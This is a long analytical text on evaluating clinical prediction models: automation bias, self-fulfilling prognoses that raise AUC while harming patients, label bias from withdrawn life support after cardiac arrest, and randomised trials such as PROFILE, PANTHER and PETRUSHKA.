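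Another option is for the AI to show the risk and leave the treatment decision entirely to the clinician. The British Shared CAIRE project compared this with other designs, and *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports the results. Twenty-one clinicians held mock consultations with actors about starting insulin or having a caesarean section. The researchers scripted the AI outputs, and some recommendations conflicted with clinical guidance. The six designs were no AI, a recommendation alone, risk information alone, both together, and two in which a chatbot spoke to the patient first.

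Clinicians generally preferred risk information without a recommendation. They liked having figures to show the patient, but felt that a recommendation made a complicated decision look simple. One obstetric clinician objected that the AI did not account for the patient's trauma from an earlier birth. Several said that disagreeing with a recommendation made them doubt themselves.

Clinicians' preference for a design does not show that it leads to better decisions. Each clinician tried only three of the six designs, and the project had no data on patient outcomes. Outside clinicians who read the transcripts agreed with 73% of the decisions, but the published figure combines all the designs, so it cannot be used to compare them. Lawton and colleagues also base their advice against AI recommendations partly on liability, and would reconsider it if the law on defective products changed. Liability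 is a reasonable concern for clinicians, but it does not show which design is best for patients.

A risk estimate can also act as a recommendation. Lawton and colleagues warn that this happens when a hospital links the estimate to a protocol that requires a particular action. In the radiotherapy study, where the centre wants to reserve treatment for patients expected to live long, a 30% estimate already suggests withholding it. Without such an expectation, an estimate may have little effect, as in the experiment where survival predictions changed only about 1% of oncologists' recommendations.

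Showing two estimates, one with treatment and one without, would be more useful than showing a single prognosis. For fast-growing tumours, the second cancer centre's randomised data would supply both, and the oncologist and patient could weigh the 20-point gain against the side effects. Producing both estimates requires much better evidence, which few models have.

### A second reviewer

A hospital can also ask a second person to check an output. Nguyen and colleagues describe Sepsis Watch, a warning system in which a rapid response nurse reviews the model's output and can escalate the case. The system was associated with faster antibiotic treatment, but it combined a model, a nurse and a new procedure, so the improvement cannot be credited to the nurse's review alone. The hospital also has to pay for the nurse's time.

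A second reviewer helps most when they make different mistakes from the first clinician. Suppose each accepts half of the AI's wrong outputs. If they decide independently, a quarter of the wrong outputs get past both, but if both accept the same ones, half still get through. The second reviewer should therefore judge the case before seeing the AI's output or the first clinician's answer.

Reviewing every case twice takes a lot of clinicians' time. Xu and colleagues suggest asking for a second human opinion only when the AI substantially changes a clinician's first assessment. In the radiotherapy example, the oncologists and the model disagree about 440 of the 1,000 patients. If the oncologists switch to the model's classification in half of these cases, the rule would require 220 second opinions. It would miss the 105 patients for whom the oncologist and the model were both wrong from the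 start.

### What a sign-off needs

Hospitals often rely on the clinician's final decision as the safeguard against wrong AI outputs. The trial of wrong ChatGPT advice is direct evidence that this safeguard is not enough on its own. Qualified, trained physicians made every final diagnosis, had other resources and did not have to use the AI, but its errors still ended up in their diagnoses. To catch a wrong output, a clinician needs enough time, information that does not come from the model, the skill to interpret that information, the authority to disagree and feedback on earlier decisions.

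The physicians in that trial had about 12 minutes per case, so a moderate amount of time is not enough by itself to keep their judgement independent. Less time is probably worse, since reviews cited by Van Zyl found more automation bias under time pressure.

Clinicians often lack independent information to check a prognosis against. An oncologist can examine the patient and notice weight loss, but cannot separately measure the chance of surviving six months. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. Under US device law, it matters whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, but a clinician may be able to read the reasons for a prediction without being able to test it.

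Expertise helps doctors resist wrong AI outputs in some tasks. Senior readers did this better than junior readers in the imaging experiments, but lung cancer specialists did no better than other doctors when the output was a prediction about immunotherapy.

Clinicians usually have the formal authority to disagree with the AI. Those in Shared CAIRE used it by asking to see the patient whenever the chatbot and the patient had already agreed on a decision. This authority may be weaker for junior staff. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), a consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor may not feel able to question a confident AI answer.

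Fear of blame can further weaken clinicians' independent judgement. The Shared CAIRE clinicians expected to be held liable if a patient came to harm, and Lawton and colleagues worry that some would protect themselves by following advice they thought second-best. An earlier paper from the group, *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, argues that the usual arrangement reduces clinicians to a "sense check" while leaving them legally accountable for recommendations they can neither fully understand nor control.

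Feedback is the condition most clearly missing for a prognosis, because results arrive months later. In the drug-label experiments, even immediate results did not correct physicians' errors. The study team could regularly send each oncologist a comparison of their first judgements, the AI predictions and the patients' outcomes. But this would show only what happened under the treatment each patient received. If a patient with a 30% survival estimate goes without radiotherapy and dies, the prediction looks right, even if radiotherapy would have kept them alive.

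## How acting on a prognosis changes the outcome it predicts

A prediction is self-fulfilling if it changes treatment in a way that makes the predicted outcome more likely. This happens when an oncologist withholds a useful treatment because of a low survival estimate.

Acting on a prediction can prevent the predicted outcome or help cause it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two kinds of hospital model. One estimates a patient's risk of readmission soon after discharge, and a high estimate triggers follow-up care that may prevent the readmission. The other estimates the risk of death, and a high estimate may lead doctors to stop life-saving treatment. The readmission model will look less accurate if the follow-up care works, while the mortality model will look more accurate if doctors stop treating patients who could have lived.

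### A policy that costs 100 lives and raises the AUC

The harm is easiest to see in the radiotherapy example with new figures. Suppose 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 500 have fast-growing ones, and the centre at first treats them all. Among patients with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Among those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. As in the original example, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

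A model trained on a centre's records correctly predicts 60% survival for patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% for those with fast-growing ones. The centre then gives radiotherapy only to patients whose predicted survival is above 50%, so those with fast-growing tumours no longer receive it.

| | Alive at six months, all treated | Dead | Alive at six months, new policy | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
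| Slow tumours | 300 | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| Fast tumours | 200 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| All patients | 500 | 500 | 400 | 600 |

For a model with only two possible predictions, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity here is the share of survivors who had the higher prediction, and specificity is the share of those who died who had the lower one. The AUC while everyone was treated was

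(300/500 + 300/500) / 2 = 0.60,

and under the new policy it is

(300/400 + 400/600) / 2 = 0.71.

The model gives every patient the same prediction as before. Its AUC rose because the new policy widened the survival gap between the two groups from 20 percentage points to 40.

The policy spared 500 people the side effects of radiotherapy, but one extra person died for every five spared. The centre could have spared just as many with no extra deaths by treating only the fast tumours. Then 500 patients would have survived and the AUC would have stayed at 0.60, so the worse policy has the higher AUC.

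The effect is smaller if oncologists do not always follow the predictions. If they withhold radiotherapy from half of the patients with fast tumours, 450 patients survive and the AUC is 0.65.

### Why accuracy on past data gives no protection

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful for a group of patients if the group's expected outcome is worse under the model-based policy than under the old one. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after doctors start using it. This definition is broader in some respects than the everyday one, since it includes a model whose use helps patients with a good outlook do even better.

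The proofs cover a simple setting with one treatment, a yes-or-no outcome and one feature with two values, such as slow or fast growth. The old policy treated everyone or no one. The new policy treats only patients whose prediction is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. The main theorem is that some models in this setting are both harmful and self-fulfilling.

The proofs also give conditions under which a model causes harm without a fall in its AUC. If doctors reserve a treatment for patients with a good predicted outcome, and the treatment does not worsen outcomes for either those patients or the rest, the AUC cannot fall. If doctors previously treated everyone, the new policy is harmful whenever the treatment was helping the patients who lose it. The radiotherapy example meets both conditions.

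Neither condition involves the model's accuracy on past data. Suppose three centres have given every patient radiotherapy and have identical records, so they train identical models with an AUC of 0.60. The centres differ only in how patients with fast-growing tumours would do without radiotherapy, which none has observed. All three then adopt the 50% threshold.

| Survival with a fast tumour and no radiotherapy | Survivors before | Survivors after | AUC after |
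|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | 400 | 0.71 |
| 40% | 500 | 500 | 0.60 |
| 45% | 500 | 525 | 0.58 |

No analysis of the old records could tell the three centres apart. Testing the model at another hospital would not help either if that hospital also treated everyone.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated many combinations of risk and treatment effect. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even without extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between groups, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The simulations do not show how often this happens in hospitals.

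### When a helpful policy lowers the AUC

Suppose a centre has never used radiotherapy for these patients. Its model predicts 60% survival for slow tumours and 20% for fast ones, with an AUC of 0.71. The centre starts giving radiotherapy to everyone whose predicted survival is below 50%. Survival with fast tumours rises to 40%, the total number of survivors rises from 400 to 500, and the AUC falls to 0.60. A team that monitored only the AUC might conclude that the model had deteriorated and withdraw it, and 100 more patients would die.

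The AUC rises when the gap between the two groups widens and falls when the gap narrows. In the proofs, only one group's treatment changes, so anyone who knows which group it was can tell from the rise or fall in AUC whether the change helped.

| Whom the new policy treats | Old policy | Whose treatment changes | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Those with a poor outlook lose it | Harm | Benefit |
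| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Those with a good outlook gain it | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor outlook | Everyone | Those with a good outlook lose it | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor outlook | No one | Those with a poor outlook gain it | Harm | Benefit |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues intend this scheme for reviewing models that hospitals have already deployed without proper evaluation, and do not recommend it for evaluating new ones.

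### What calibration can and cannot reveal

Calibration is more informative than the AUC in these examples. At the centre that withdrew radiotherapy, the model predicted 40% survival for fast tumours, and 20% survived. At the centre that introduced it, the model predicted 20% survival, and 40% survived. The direction of the error shows whether patients did worse or better than expected, although a change in the mix of patients or in other care could produce the same error.

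A second theorem concerns a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment. If its prediction for a group matched the survival rate under the old treatment policy and still matches it under the new one, the group's survival rate has not changed. Either the group's treatment stayed the same, or changing it made no difference to survival.

The theorem shows only that using the model did not change the outcome it predicts, so Van Amsterdam and colleagues go too far in concluding that such a model is useless for decision-making. If the centre had withdrawn radiotherapy from the slow tumours instead, every survival rate would have stayed the same and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated, but 500 people would have avoided the side effects.

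The theorem also conflicts with a common view of monitoring. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) argues that calibration error over time should be a primary unit of clinical risk. By that measure, the centre that lost 100 patients and the centre that saved 100 would look equally risky, because both models were wrong by 20 points for the same group.

Hospitals often respond to poor calibration by retraining the model on recent data. At the harmful centre, retraining would lower the prediction for fast tumours from 40% to 20%. The new model would be perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.71, and further accuracy checks would show no problem. But patients with fast tumours would still go without a treatment that doubles their chance of surviving six months.

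Computer scientists call this field performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), defines a model as performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the data that its own use produces. The retrained radiotherapy model fits that definition. Its predictions are also more accurate than the original ones. The average squared gap between prediction and outcome fell from 0.24, when everyone was treated, to 0.20 now, because deaths are easier to predict when more people in a group die. Choosing the model with the smallest prediction error would therefore favour the harmful policy.

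A fixed policy can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model used to decide who may have ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In this example, hospitals do not offer ECMO to patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10%, who might include people with severe lung injury after a stem-cell transplant. If ECMO improved enough to help these patients, the hospitals' data would not show the improvement, because no such patient would receive the treatment.

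### Limits of the proofs

Real models use many features and produce a range of predictions, so patients with the same estimate can differ in how much they gain from treatment. If a new policy helped some of these patients and harmed an equal number of others, the model would stay well calibrated even though the policy greatly affected both groups.

The proofs apply only to hospitals that treat everyone or no one, and few do. Where doctors already chose patients individually, a model may lead them to treat more people in one group and fewer in another. A rise in the AUC could then come from a gain in one group, a loss in the other, or both, and the table above would not apply. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to future work. The basic problem remains, because past data come from past treatment decisions.

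### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

People whose hearts have been restarted after a cardiac arrest may stay in a coma because their brains went without oxygen. Doctors estimate the chance of recovery from reflexes, brain recordings, scans and blood tests. If the chance looks poor, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient usually dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical 62-year-old, Hans, who dies this way. The decision may have been reasonable, but because Hans died after life support was withdrawn, nobody will ever find out if the prognosis was wrong.

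Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many patients might have recovered. Of 2,391 comatose patients at a Pittsburgh centre, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Another 340 had a clearly poor outcome, either brain death or discharge while still unresponsive. Nobody knows what continued treatment would have achieved for the other 1,431. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological outlook, and 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest.

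Three or four experts reviewed each of the 1,431 cases, and each independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. At least one expert put the chance at 1% or more in 913 cases (64%), and all the experts reviewing the case did so in 227 (16%).

The 64% figure is easy to misread because its threshold is only a 1% chance. At least one expert gave the patient a chance of 10% or more in 203 cases, and all the experts did so in just 18. The abstract also describes all 1,431 patients as having died after withdrawal of life support, although 564 were in the group with organ failure or another arrest. Elmer and colleagues included that group because doctors may have limited those patients' treatment in ways the records did not show.

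The experts' estimates may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. The experts knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where mistaken prognoses can go undiscovered because life support is withdrawn. When the researchers mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing their outcomes, the experts gave each of them a more than 25% chance of recovery. The experts can evidently recognise patients with good prospects, but this result does not test how well they judge doubtful cases.

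Any model trained on such records needs a label for the patients whose treatment was stopped before anyone could see whether they would recover. Counting them all as failures is correct only if doctors were always right to stop treatment, and a model trained this way partly learns to predict when doctors stop. Leaving them out makes the remaining patients unrepresentative. Counting them all as possible recoveries would raise the share of good outcomes in Pittsburgh from 26% to 86%, a range too wide to be useful.

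In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the expert estimates as substitute labels. They tested models separately on patients with known outcomes and on 1,429 patients without them. Models with similar AUCs on the known outcomes could give very different probabilities for the patients without them. Training a model to agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes. There is no way to tell which model was right about the patients without known outcomes, but a hospital that chose between models by their AUC on known outcomes would ignore more than half of its cases.

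### Studying patients who stay on life support

A more direct way to avoid the bias is to follow patients whose life support continues. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 people at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome and 68 were severely disabled or dead.

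Tests in the first week sometimes wrongly predicted a poor outcome. Of the patients given each test who went on to do well, 17% had lost eye reflexes and 11% had a brain recording that guidelines class as highly malignant. By day 14 these figures had fallen to 3% and 0%. None of the 16 patients with two or more bad results by then had a good outcome.

This is evidence that some very poor prognoses are correct. Goetze and colleagues point out that studies in South Korea and Italy, where withdrawal played little or no part, found the same for combinations of bad results. But there were only 16 patients, so the true share who would recover could be as high as about 20%. The combination also identified fewer than a quarter of the patients who did badly, so it leaves most prognoses uncertain.

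The study did not fully prevent self-fulfilling predictions, because doctors and families saw the test results and could still limit treatment after four weeks. The researchers also had to exclude patients whose doctors withdrew life support earlier. Those patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did badly on continued treatment, which suggests that few of them would have recovered.

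Timing matters because false alarms were concentrated in the first week. Guidelines advise doctors to wait at least 72 hours before making a prognosis, but in the Pittsburgh data a quarter of withdrawals for a poor neurological outlook came within 37 hours of the arrest. The 2026 review *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* also found that withdrawal after severe brain injury often happens within days of admission.

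Trials can set stricter rules. In TEMP-CARE, a trial of fever control after cardiac arrest, doctors may not withdraw life support for a presumed poor outcome until a physician makes a formal prognosis at 72 hours or later. Under the protocol, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, this physician does not know which treatment the patient received and makes no recommendation about withdrawal. Blinding keeps opinions about the treatment from biasing the comparison between the trial's two arms, but a mistaken prognosis can still lead to a death in either arm.

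Researchers can also hide a new test's results from the treating team, so that the test cannot influence the outcome it is supposed to predict. The German team could not do this because the tests were part of routine care. Hiding results is easier with a new AI model because nobody depends on its output yet.

### Predictions for each treatment

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend replacing the single prognosis with an estimate of the outcome under each available treatment. The centre in the example could not build such a model from its own records, because it had treated everyone. It would need a large randomised trial with detailed patient data, or records from places where similar patients went untreated for reasons unrelated to their prognosis. Researchers would also have to test how well the model estimates the effects of treatment. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026)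 warns that a model can remain accurate under existing care but be unreliable in predicting what would happen under a different treatment.

### Monitoring treatment and outcomes

A hospital that has deployed a model can track how treatment and survival change in each group of patients. At the radiotherapy centre, a report would show that radiotherapy use among patients with fast tumours fell from 100% to 0%, and that their six-month survival fell from 40% to 20%. Staff would see a problem in these figures even though the AUC had improved. Van Amsterdam and colleagues observed that US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focused mostly on predictive performance.

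Before-and-after comparisons can mislead, because a new drug or a change in referrals may arrive at the same time as the model. Randomising which oncologists see the predictions avoids this problem, because any difference beyond chance between the two groups' patient survival is then due to the model. In the example, if oncologists who saw the predictions always deferred to them, 40% of their patients would survive, compared with 50% of the other oncologists' patients.

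As a separate safeguard for retraining, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would slow the feedback, but the model would then rely more on patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis, and those patients were probably healthier than predicted.

### Detecting whether predictions change outcomes

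In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose a test for self-fulfilling and self-defeating effects that can be run before a model is trained. Researchers assign predictions at random and compare the outcomes of people who received different ones. Because the assignment is random, any difference beyond chance must come from how others acted on the predictions.

If the outcome occurs in a share *a* of one group and *b* of the other, their formula for the number of people needed in each group is

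*N* = 3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²].

Suppose predictions are assigned at random and oncologists follow every one. Among patients with fast tumours, 40% of those given a "good" prediction would survive, compared with 20% of those given a "bad" one. With about 40 patients per group, that expected difference would only just reach statistical significance. Among all patients, the survival rates would be 50% and 40%, and reaching significance would take about 190 per group. For rates of 50% and 48%, it would take about 4,800. These numbers are too low for planning a study, because about half of studies this size would miss the effect. Having an 80% chance of detecting it would take roughly twice as many patients.

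The test also pools everyone, so it can miss an effect that helps some patients and harms others. Gower-Winter and Krempl tried it on simulated effects and on data from an online fashion shop, not in a hospital. They raise concerns about the ethics of such experiments, and giving oncologists random survival predictions for real patients would be unethical. Randomising whether an oncologist sees a genuine prediction would answer a similar question without deceiving anyone.

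Even a good trial becomes outdated when developers update the model. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, use data from an earlier trial to calculate a range for the effect of a new version. They assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one, and that predictions do not change the true answer. Those assumptions can hold for a model that detects pneumonia on an X-ray, because the software's report does not change whether the patient has pneumonia. The second assumption fails for the radiotherapy model, because whether a patient is alive in six months depends partly on what the oncologist does after seeing the prediction.

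## Randomised trials of care guided by model outputs

A randomised trial of a model may randomise which patients get a treatment or which patients' doctors see the model's output, and these two designs measure different effects.

### What each design can show

The most direct design compares output-guided care with usual care, so the result depends on what usual care is as well as on the model. In the latest version of the radiotherapy example, treatment raises survival from 20% to 40% for the half of patients with fast tumours and makes no difference to the rest. A trial comparing the centre's rule of treating only slow tumours with its earlier practice of treating everyone would reveal the harm, with 40% survival under the rule instead of 50%. At a hospital that usually treats nobody, survival would be 40% in both arms and the rule would look harmless.

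Such a trial may also need a very large number of patients, because many of them would get the same treatment in either arm. The difference between the arms is

share of patients whose treatment changes × average effect of the change.

In the example, the difference is 50% × 20 points, or 10 points. If the output changed treatment for only 5% of patients, the difference would be 1 point, and detecting it would take roughly 100 times as many patients.

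Alternatively, researchers can classify everyone and then randomise the treatment within each class. This design separates the value of the output from the value of the treatment. It gives the average outcome with and without treatment in both classes, and from these four figures researchers can calculate what any treatment rule based on the classes would achieve, including untried ones. In the example, they would find that the model is useful if doctors treat only the fast tumours, which spares half of the patients the side effects without increasing deaths. The hormone therapy test in RTOG 9408 used a cheaper version of this design, in which researchers applied the model to the patients of a finished trial. Neither version shows what doctors would do with the output, because researchers assign the treatment at random.

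A trial can also enrol only one class of patients. If it randomised only patients with fast tumours, it would show that radiotherapy doubles their survival. But the centre would not learn whether radiotherapy also helps patients with slow tumours, so it could not judge whether classifying patients is worthwhile.

The last design randomises clinicians or wards instead of patients. An oncologist who sees predictions for some patients may start to think differently about the others, which would shrink the difference between the arms. Assigning whole clinicians avoids this, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information. With *m* patients per clinician and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the trial needs

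1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

times as many patients. For ten oncologists with 100 patients each and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 2.98, and the 1,000 patients provide about as much information as 336 would if chance assigned them individually.

### PROFILE: a test that did not help choose treatment

Crohn's disease is a chronic inflammation of the bowel with unpredictable flares. Doctors have usually started with milder treatment and stepped it up after each flare, partly because of concerns about the cost and safety of stronger drugs. In earlier studies, a blood test based on the activity of 17 genes divided patients into two groups of about equal size, one of which was more likely to need stronger treatment later.

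The PROFILE trial tested whether this classification could guide treatment from the start. *A biomarker-stratified comparison of top-down versus accelerated step-up treatment strategies for patients* (Noor, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 386 newly diagnosed adults in the UK. The trial randomly assigned half of the patients in each class to immediate treatment with infliximab, an antibody that blocks inflammation, plus an immune-suppressing drug. The other half had the usual stepwise treatment and received infliximab only after a second flare. Patients and doctors knew the treatment but not the test result.

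The researchers expected early treatment to raise the remission rate from 30% to 70% in the high-risk class and from 80% to 90% in the low-risk class. The benefits would be 40 and 10 percentage points, an interaction of 30 points. According to the protocol, *PRedicting Outcomes For Crohn's dIsease using a moLecular biomarkEr (PROFILE)*, low-risk patients could then avoid unnecessary immune suppression.

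Of the patients who had early intensive treatment, 79% stayed in remission for 48 weeks without further steroids or surgery, compared with 15% of the others. The benefit differed between the two classes by only 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −15 to 15). The interval excludes the 30-point difference the researchers had expected, which makes this much stronger evidence against such a difference than a non-significant result alone. A 10-point difference is still possible, but it would hardly affect the choice of treatment, because the average benefit was 64 points.

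The test did not predict prognosis either, since the time to a first or second flare was similar in both classes. Noor and colleagues are unsure why, but one of their explanations is that doctors in PROFILE monitored patients more closely and stepped up treatment sooner than doctors at the hospitals where the test was developed. The test's original label was the need for stronger treatment, which depends on doctors' habits as well as on the disease.

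Other trial designs could have made this useless test look excellent. A trial might have given early intensive treatment to the high-risk half and stepwise treatment to the low-risk half, and compared them with patients who all received the usual stepwise treatment. About 47% of the test-guided patients would have stayed in remission, compared with 15% of the others. Choosing who got early treatment by coin toss would have done just as well, and treating everyone early would have raised the figure to 79%. A trial that enrolled only high-risk patients would have found that early treatment raised remission by about 64 percentage points, and doctors might have concluded that low-risk patients did not need it.

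The 64-point benefit of early treatment also needs careful interpretation, because a single flare at any time counted as failure and patients in the stepwise group could get infliximab only after having flares. At week 48, 78% of the early group and 74% of the stepwise group had few or no symptoms. But the early group had one abdominal operation and the stepwise group had ten, a difference that is hard to attribute to patients or doctors knowing which treatment was given.

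### PANTHER: treatment by class in severe lung injury

PANTHER is using the same design for the hyperinflammatory and hypoinflammatory classes of ARDS. Before randomisation, an algorithm uses blood levels of two inflammatory proteins and bicarbonate to assign each patient's class, according to *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care*. In the American part of the trial, patients in each class then have an equal chance of receiving simvastatin (a cholesterol-lowering drug), baricitinib (a rheumatoid arthritis drug) or usual care, according to UCSF's *Precision Medicine Adaptive Network Platform Trial in Hypoxemic Acute Respiratory Failure*.

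*PANTHER*, an episode of the podcast *In the Interim*, gives the trial's main outcome as the number of days a patient is alive without organ support in the first 28 days, with death counted as −1. Researchers analyse the results at intervals and can stop a drug for one class of patients while continuing it for the other.

PANTHER includes simvastatin because of an earlier trial, HARP-2, which found no benefit across all ARDS patients. *Challenges in ARDS Definition, Management, and Identification of Effective Personalized Therapies* describes a later analysis of the HARP-2 data, in which the drug improved survival in the hyperinflammatory class. *ARDS Subphenotypes as a Guide to Therapy and Enrollment into Therapeutic Trials* questions the use of simvastatin in PANTHER because no validation study has confirmed a benefit from selecting patients this way, and the original finding may be a false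 positive. This is a good reason not to choose treatment by class yet, but a weak argument against a trial that tests the drug in both classes. Ireland's Health Research Board's *A harmonized platform for randomized adaptive clinical trials* says both drugs will be tested in both classes because nobody knows yet who benefits most.

Timing may be a bigger problem. PANTHER classifies each patient only once, but a simvastatin course can last 28 days, and in the Dutch data the share of patients classed as hyperinflammatory fell by more than half in two days. If the drug works only while inflammation is high, some patients whose inflammation subsides quickly will dilute its apparent effect.

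The trial has no results yet. *Precision medicine Adaptive Network platform Trial in Hypoxaemic acutE respiratory failuRe* (2025), its entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, listed it as recruiting in September 2026. In April 2026 the host of In the Interim, who sits on the trial's data monitoring board, said that the board had not yet seen any data. Tundra Space's copy of the American registry entry gives a target of 300 patients, a start in September 2026 and completion in 2030. If a third of them are hyperinflammatory, only about 33 patients in that class will receive each drug, so the American part is unlikely to settle the question alone.

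### PETRUSHKA: choosing an antidepressant

PETRUSHKA is a web tool that helps a clinician and a patient with depression choose an antidepressant. Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression Combining Individual Choices*, explain how it works. For each patient and drug X, it calculates

predicted symptoms on X = predicted symptoms on fluoxetine + effect of X relative to fluoxetine.

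The first term is a prognosis based on the health records of 187,757 people in England who took fluoxetine. The second is a treatment effect from 130 randomised trials with about 40,000 participants. The tool therefore gives a separate prediction for each treatment, and its comparison between drugs comes from randomised data.

The tool also predicts how likely the patient is to stop each drug and to have each of 30 side effects. Symptoms, stopping and side effects each make up a third of a drug's score. The patient says which side effects matter most, and the tool weights the side-effect third accordingly. The clinician and patient then see the three highest-scoring drugs, but learn a drug's name only after choosing it.

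The trial, published in *JAMA* in 2026, compared this process with usual care. HMP Global Learning Network's *Decision Tool Reduces Antidepressant Dropout in Major Depressive Disorder* reports that the trial randomised 540 adults at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK, and that the main analysis included 493 of them. By eight weeks, 41 of 241 patients (17%) in the PETRUSHKA group had stopped their antidepressant, compared with 69 of 252 (27%) in usual care. The relative risk was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88). About 9% of the PETRUSHKA group and about 16% of the usual-care group stopped because of side effects.

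A patient who stops a drug may switch to a better one, so stopping is not always a bad result. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports that 15 patients in the PETRUSHKA group and 27 in usual care had switched to another antidepressant by eight weeks. Symptoms are a more direct measure of benefit. Patients' own ratings did not differ between the groups at eight weeks. At 24 weeks, the average depression score was 7.1 with PETRUSHKA and 9.2 with usual care, on a scale from 0 to 27. Anxiety was also lower with PETRUSHKA.

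There are two reasons to doubt the 24-week result. The depression scores cover only 129 patients in each group, about half of those eligible. If the missing patients in the PETRUSHKA group were 2 points worse off than those missing from usual care, the overall difference would disappear. Patients also knew whether the tool had helped choose their drug, which may have made them more hopeful. Psychiatric News' *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026) notes that assessors who did not know the patients' groups found no significant difference in symptoms at eight or 24 weeks. The University of Oxford developed the tool, and its press release, *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes*, mentions neither problem and refers to "strong evidence".

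The eight-week result has few missing data, but the lack of blinding affects it too, because patients who believe a drug suits them may put up with more side effects. Gratzer (2026), in a newsletter on psychiatric research, quotes the researchers' explanation that a double-blind trial would have been unethical because a placebo tool would have given random recommendations. Random recommendations would be unethical, but a placebo tool could instead recommend drugs that are good choices for most people. In the HCPLive interview *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, the lead researcher said the team's next study would be double-blind.

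Even if the benefit is real, it may not come from the predictions. Cipriani accepts that the trial cannot separate the effect of a better-matched drug from the effect of asking patients what they want, and says a factorial trial might. Such a trial would have four groups: predictions alone, a discussion of preferences alone, both, and neither. Gregory Simon, who wrote the accompanying editorial in *JAMA*, puts more emphasis on preferences. The tool's design gives him some support, because it applies the same odds ratios to every patient for stopping treatment and for each side effect. Each of these predictions therefore ranks the drugs in the same order for everyone, and only the symptom predictions and the patient's preferences are likely to change the overall order much.

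The benefit may also come from the drugs themselves. According to Psychiatric News, 81% of the PETRUSHKA group received mirtazapine, escitalopram or vortioxetine, while 52% of the usual-care group received sertraline. If those three drugs are generally easier to tolerate, doctors could get the same benefit by prescribing them more often, without individual prediction. The same ambiguity would have made the Crohn's test look useful. A trial comparing the tool with a short fixed list of well-tolerated drugs could resolve it.

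The researchers and Simon suggest that the tool helps less when a psychiatrist prescribes, because psychiatrists know more antidepressants. In primary care, 16% of patients stopped with PETRUSHKA and 28% without it, while there was no significant difference among psychiatrists' patients. By subtraction, however, psychiatrists treated only 33 patients in the main analysis. Five of 15 stopped with the tool and three of 18 without it, and these are far too few patients to support any conclusion about psychiatrists.

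### An alert about the risk of death

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested a model that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a hospital patient's risk of dying. The trial included 15,965 patients of 39 physicians at two hospitals in Taiwan. The model analysed every patient's ECG, but physicians received reports for only a random half of the patients. The report included a warning if the patient's risk score was above the 95th percentile for the general patient population. About 10% of the patients in the trial scored above that threshold.

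Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the control group had died, a hazard ratio of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The reduction was mainly in patients with high-risk ECGs, where the hazard ratio was 0.69. High-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care than those in the control group. The researchers had chosen mortality as the outcome in advance, and it is hard to bias. Topol writes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI had focused on mortality.

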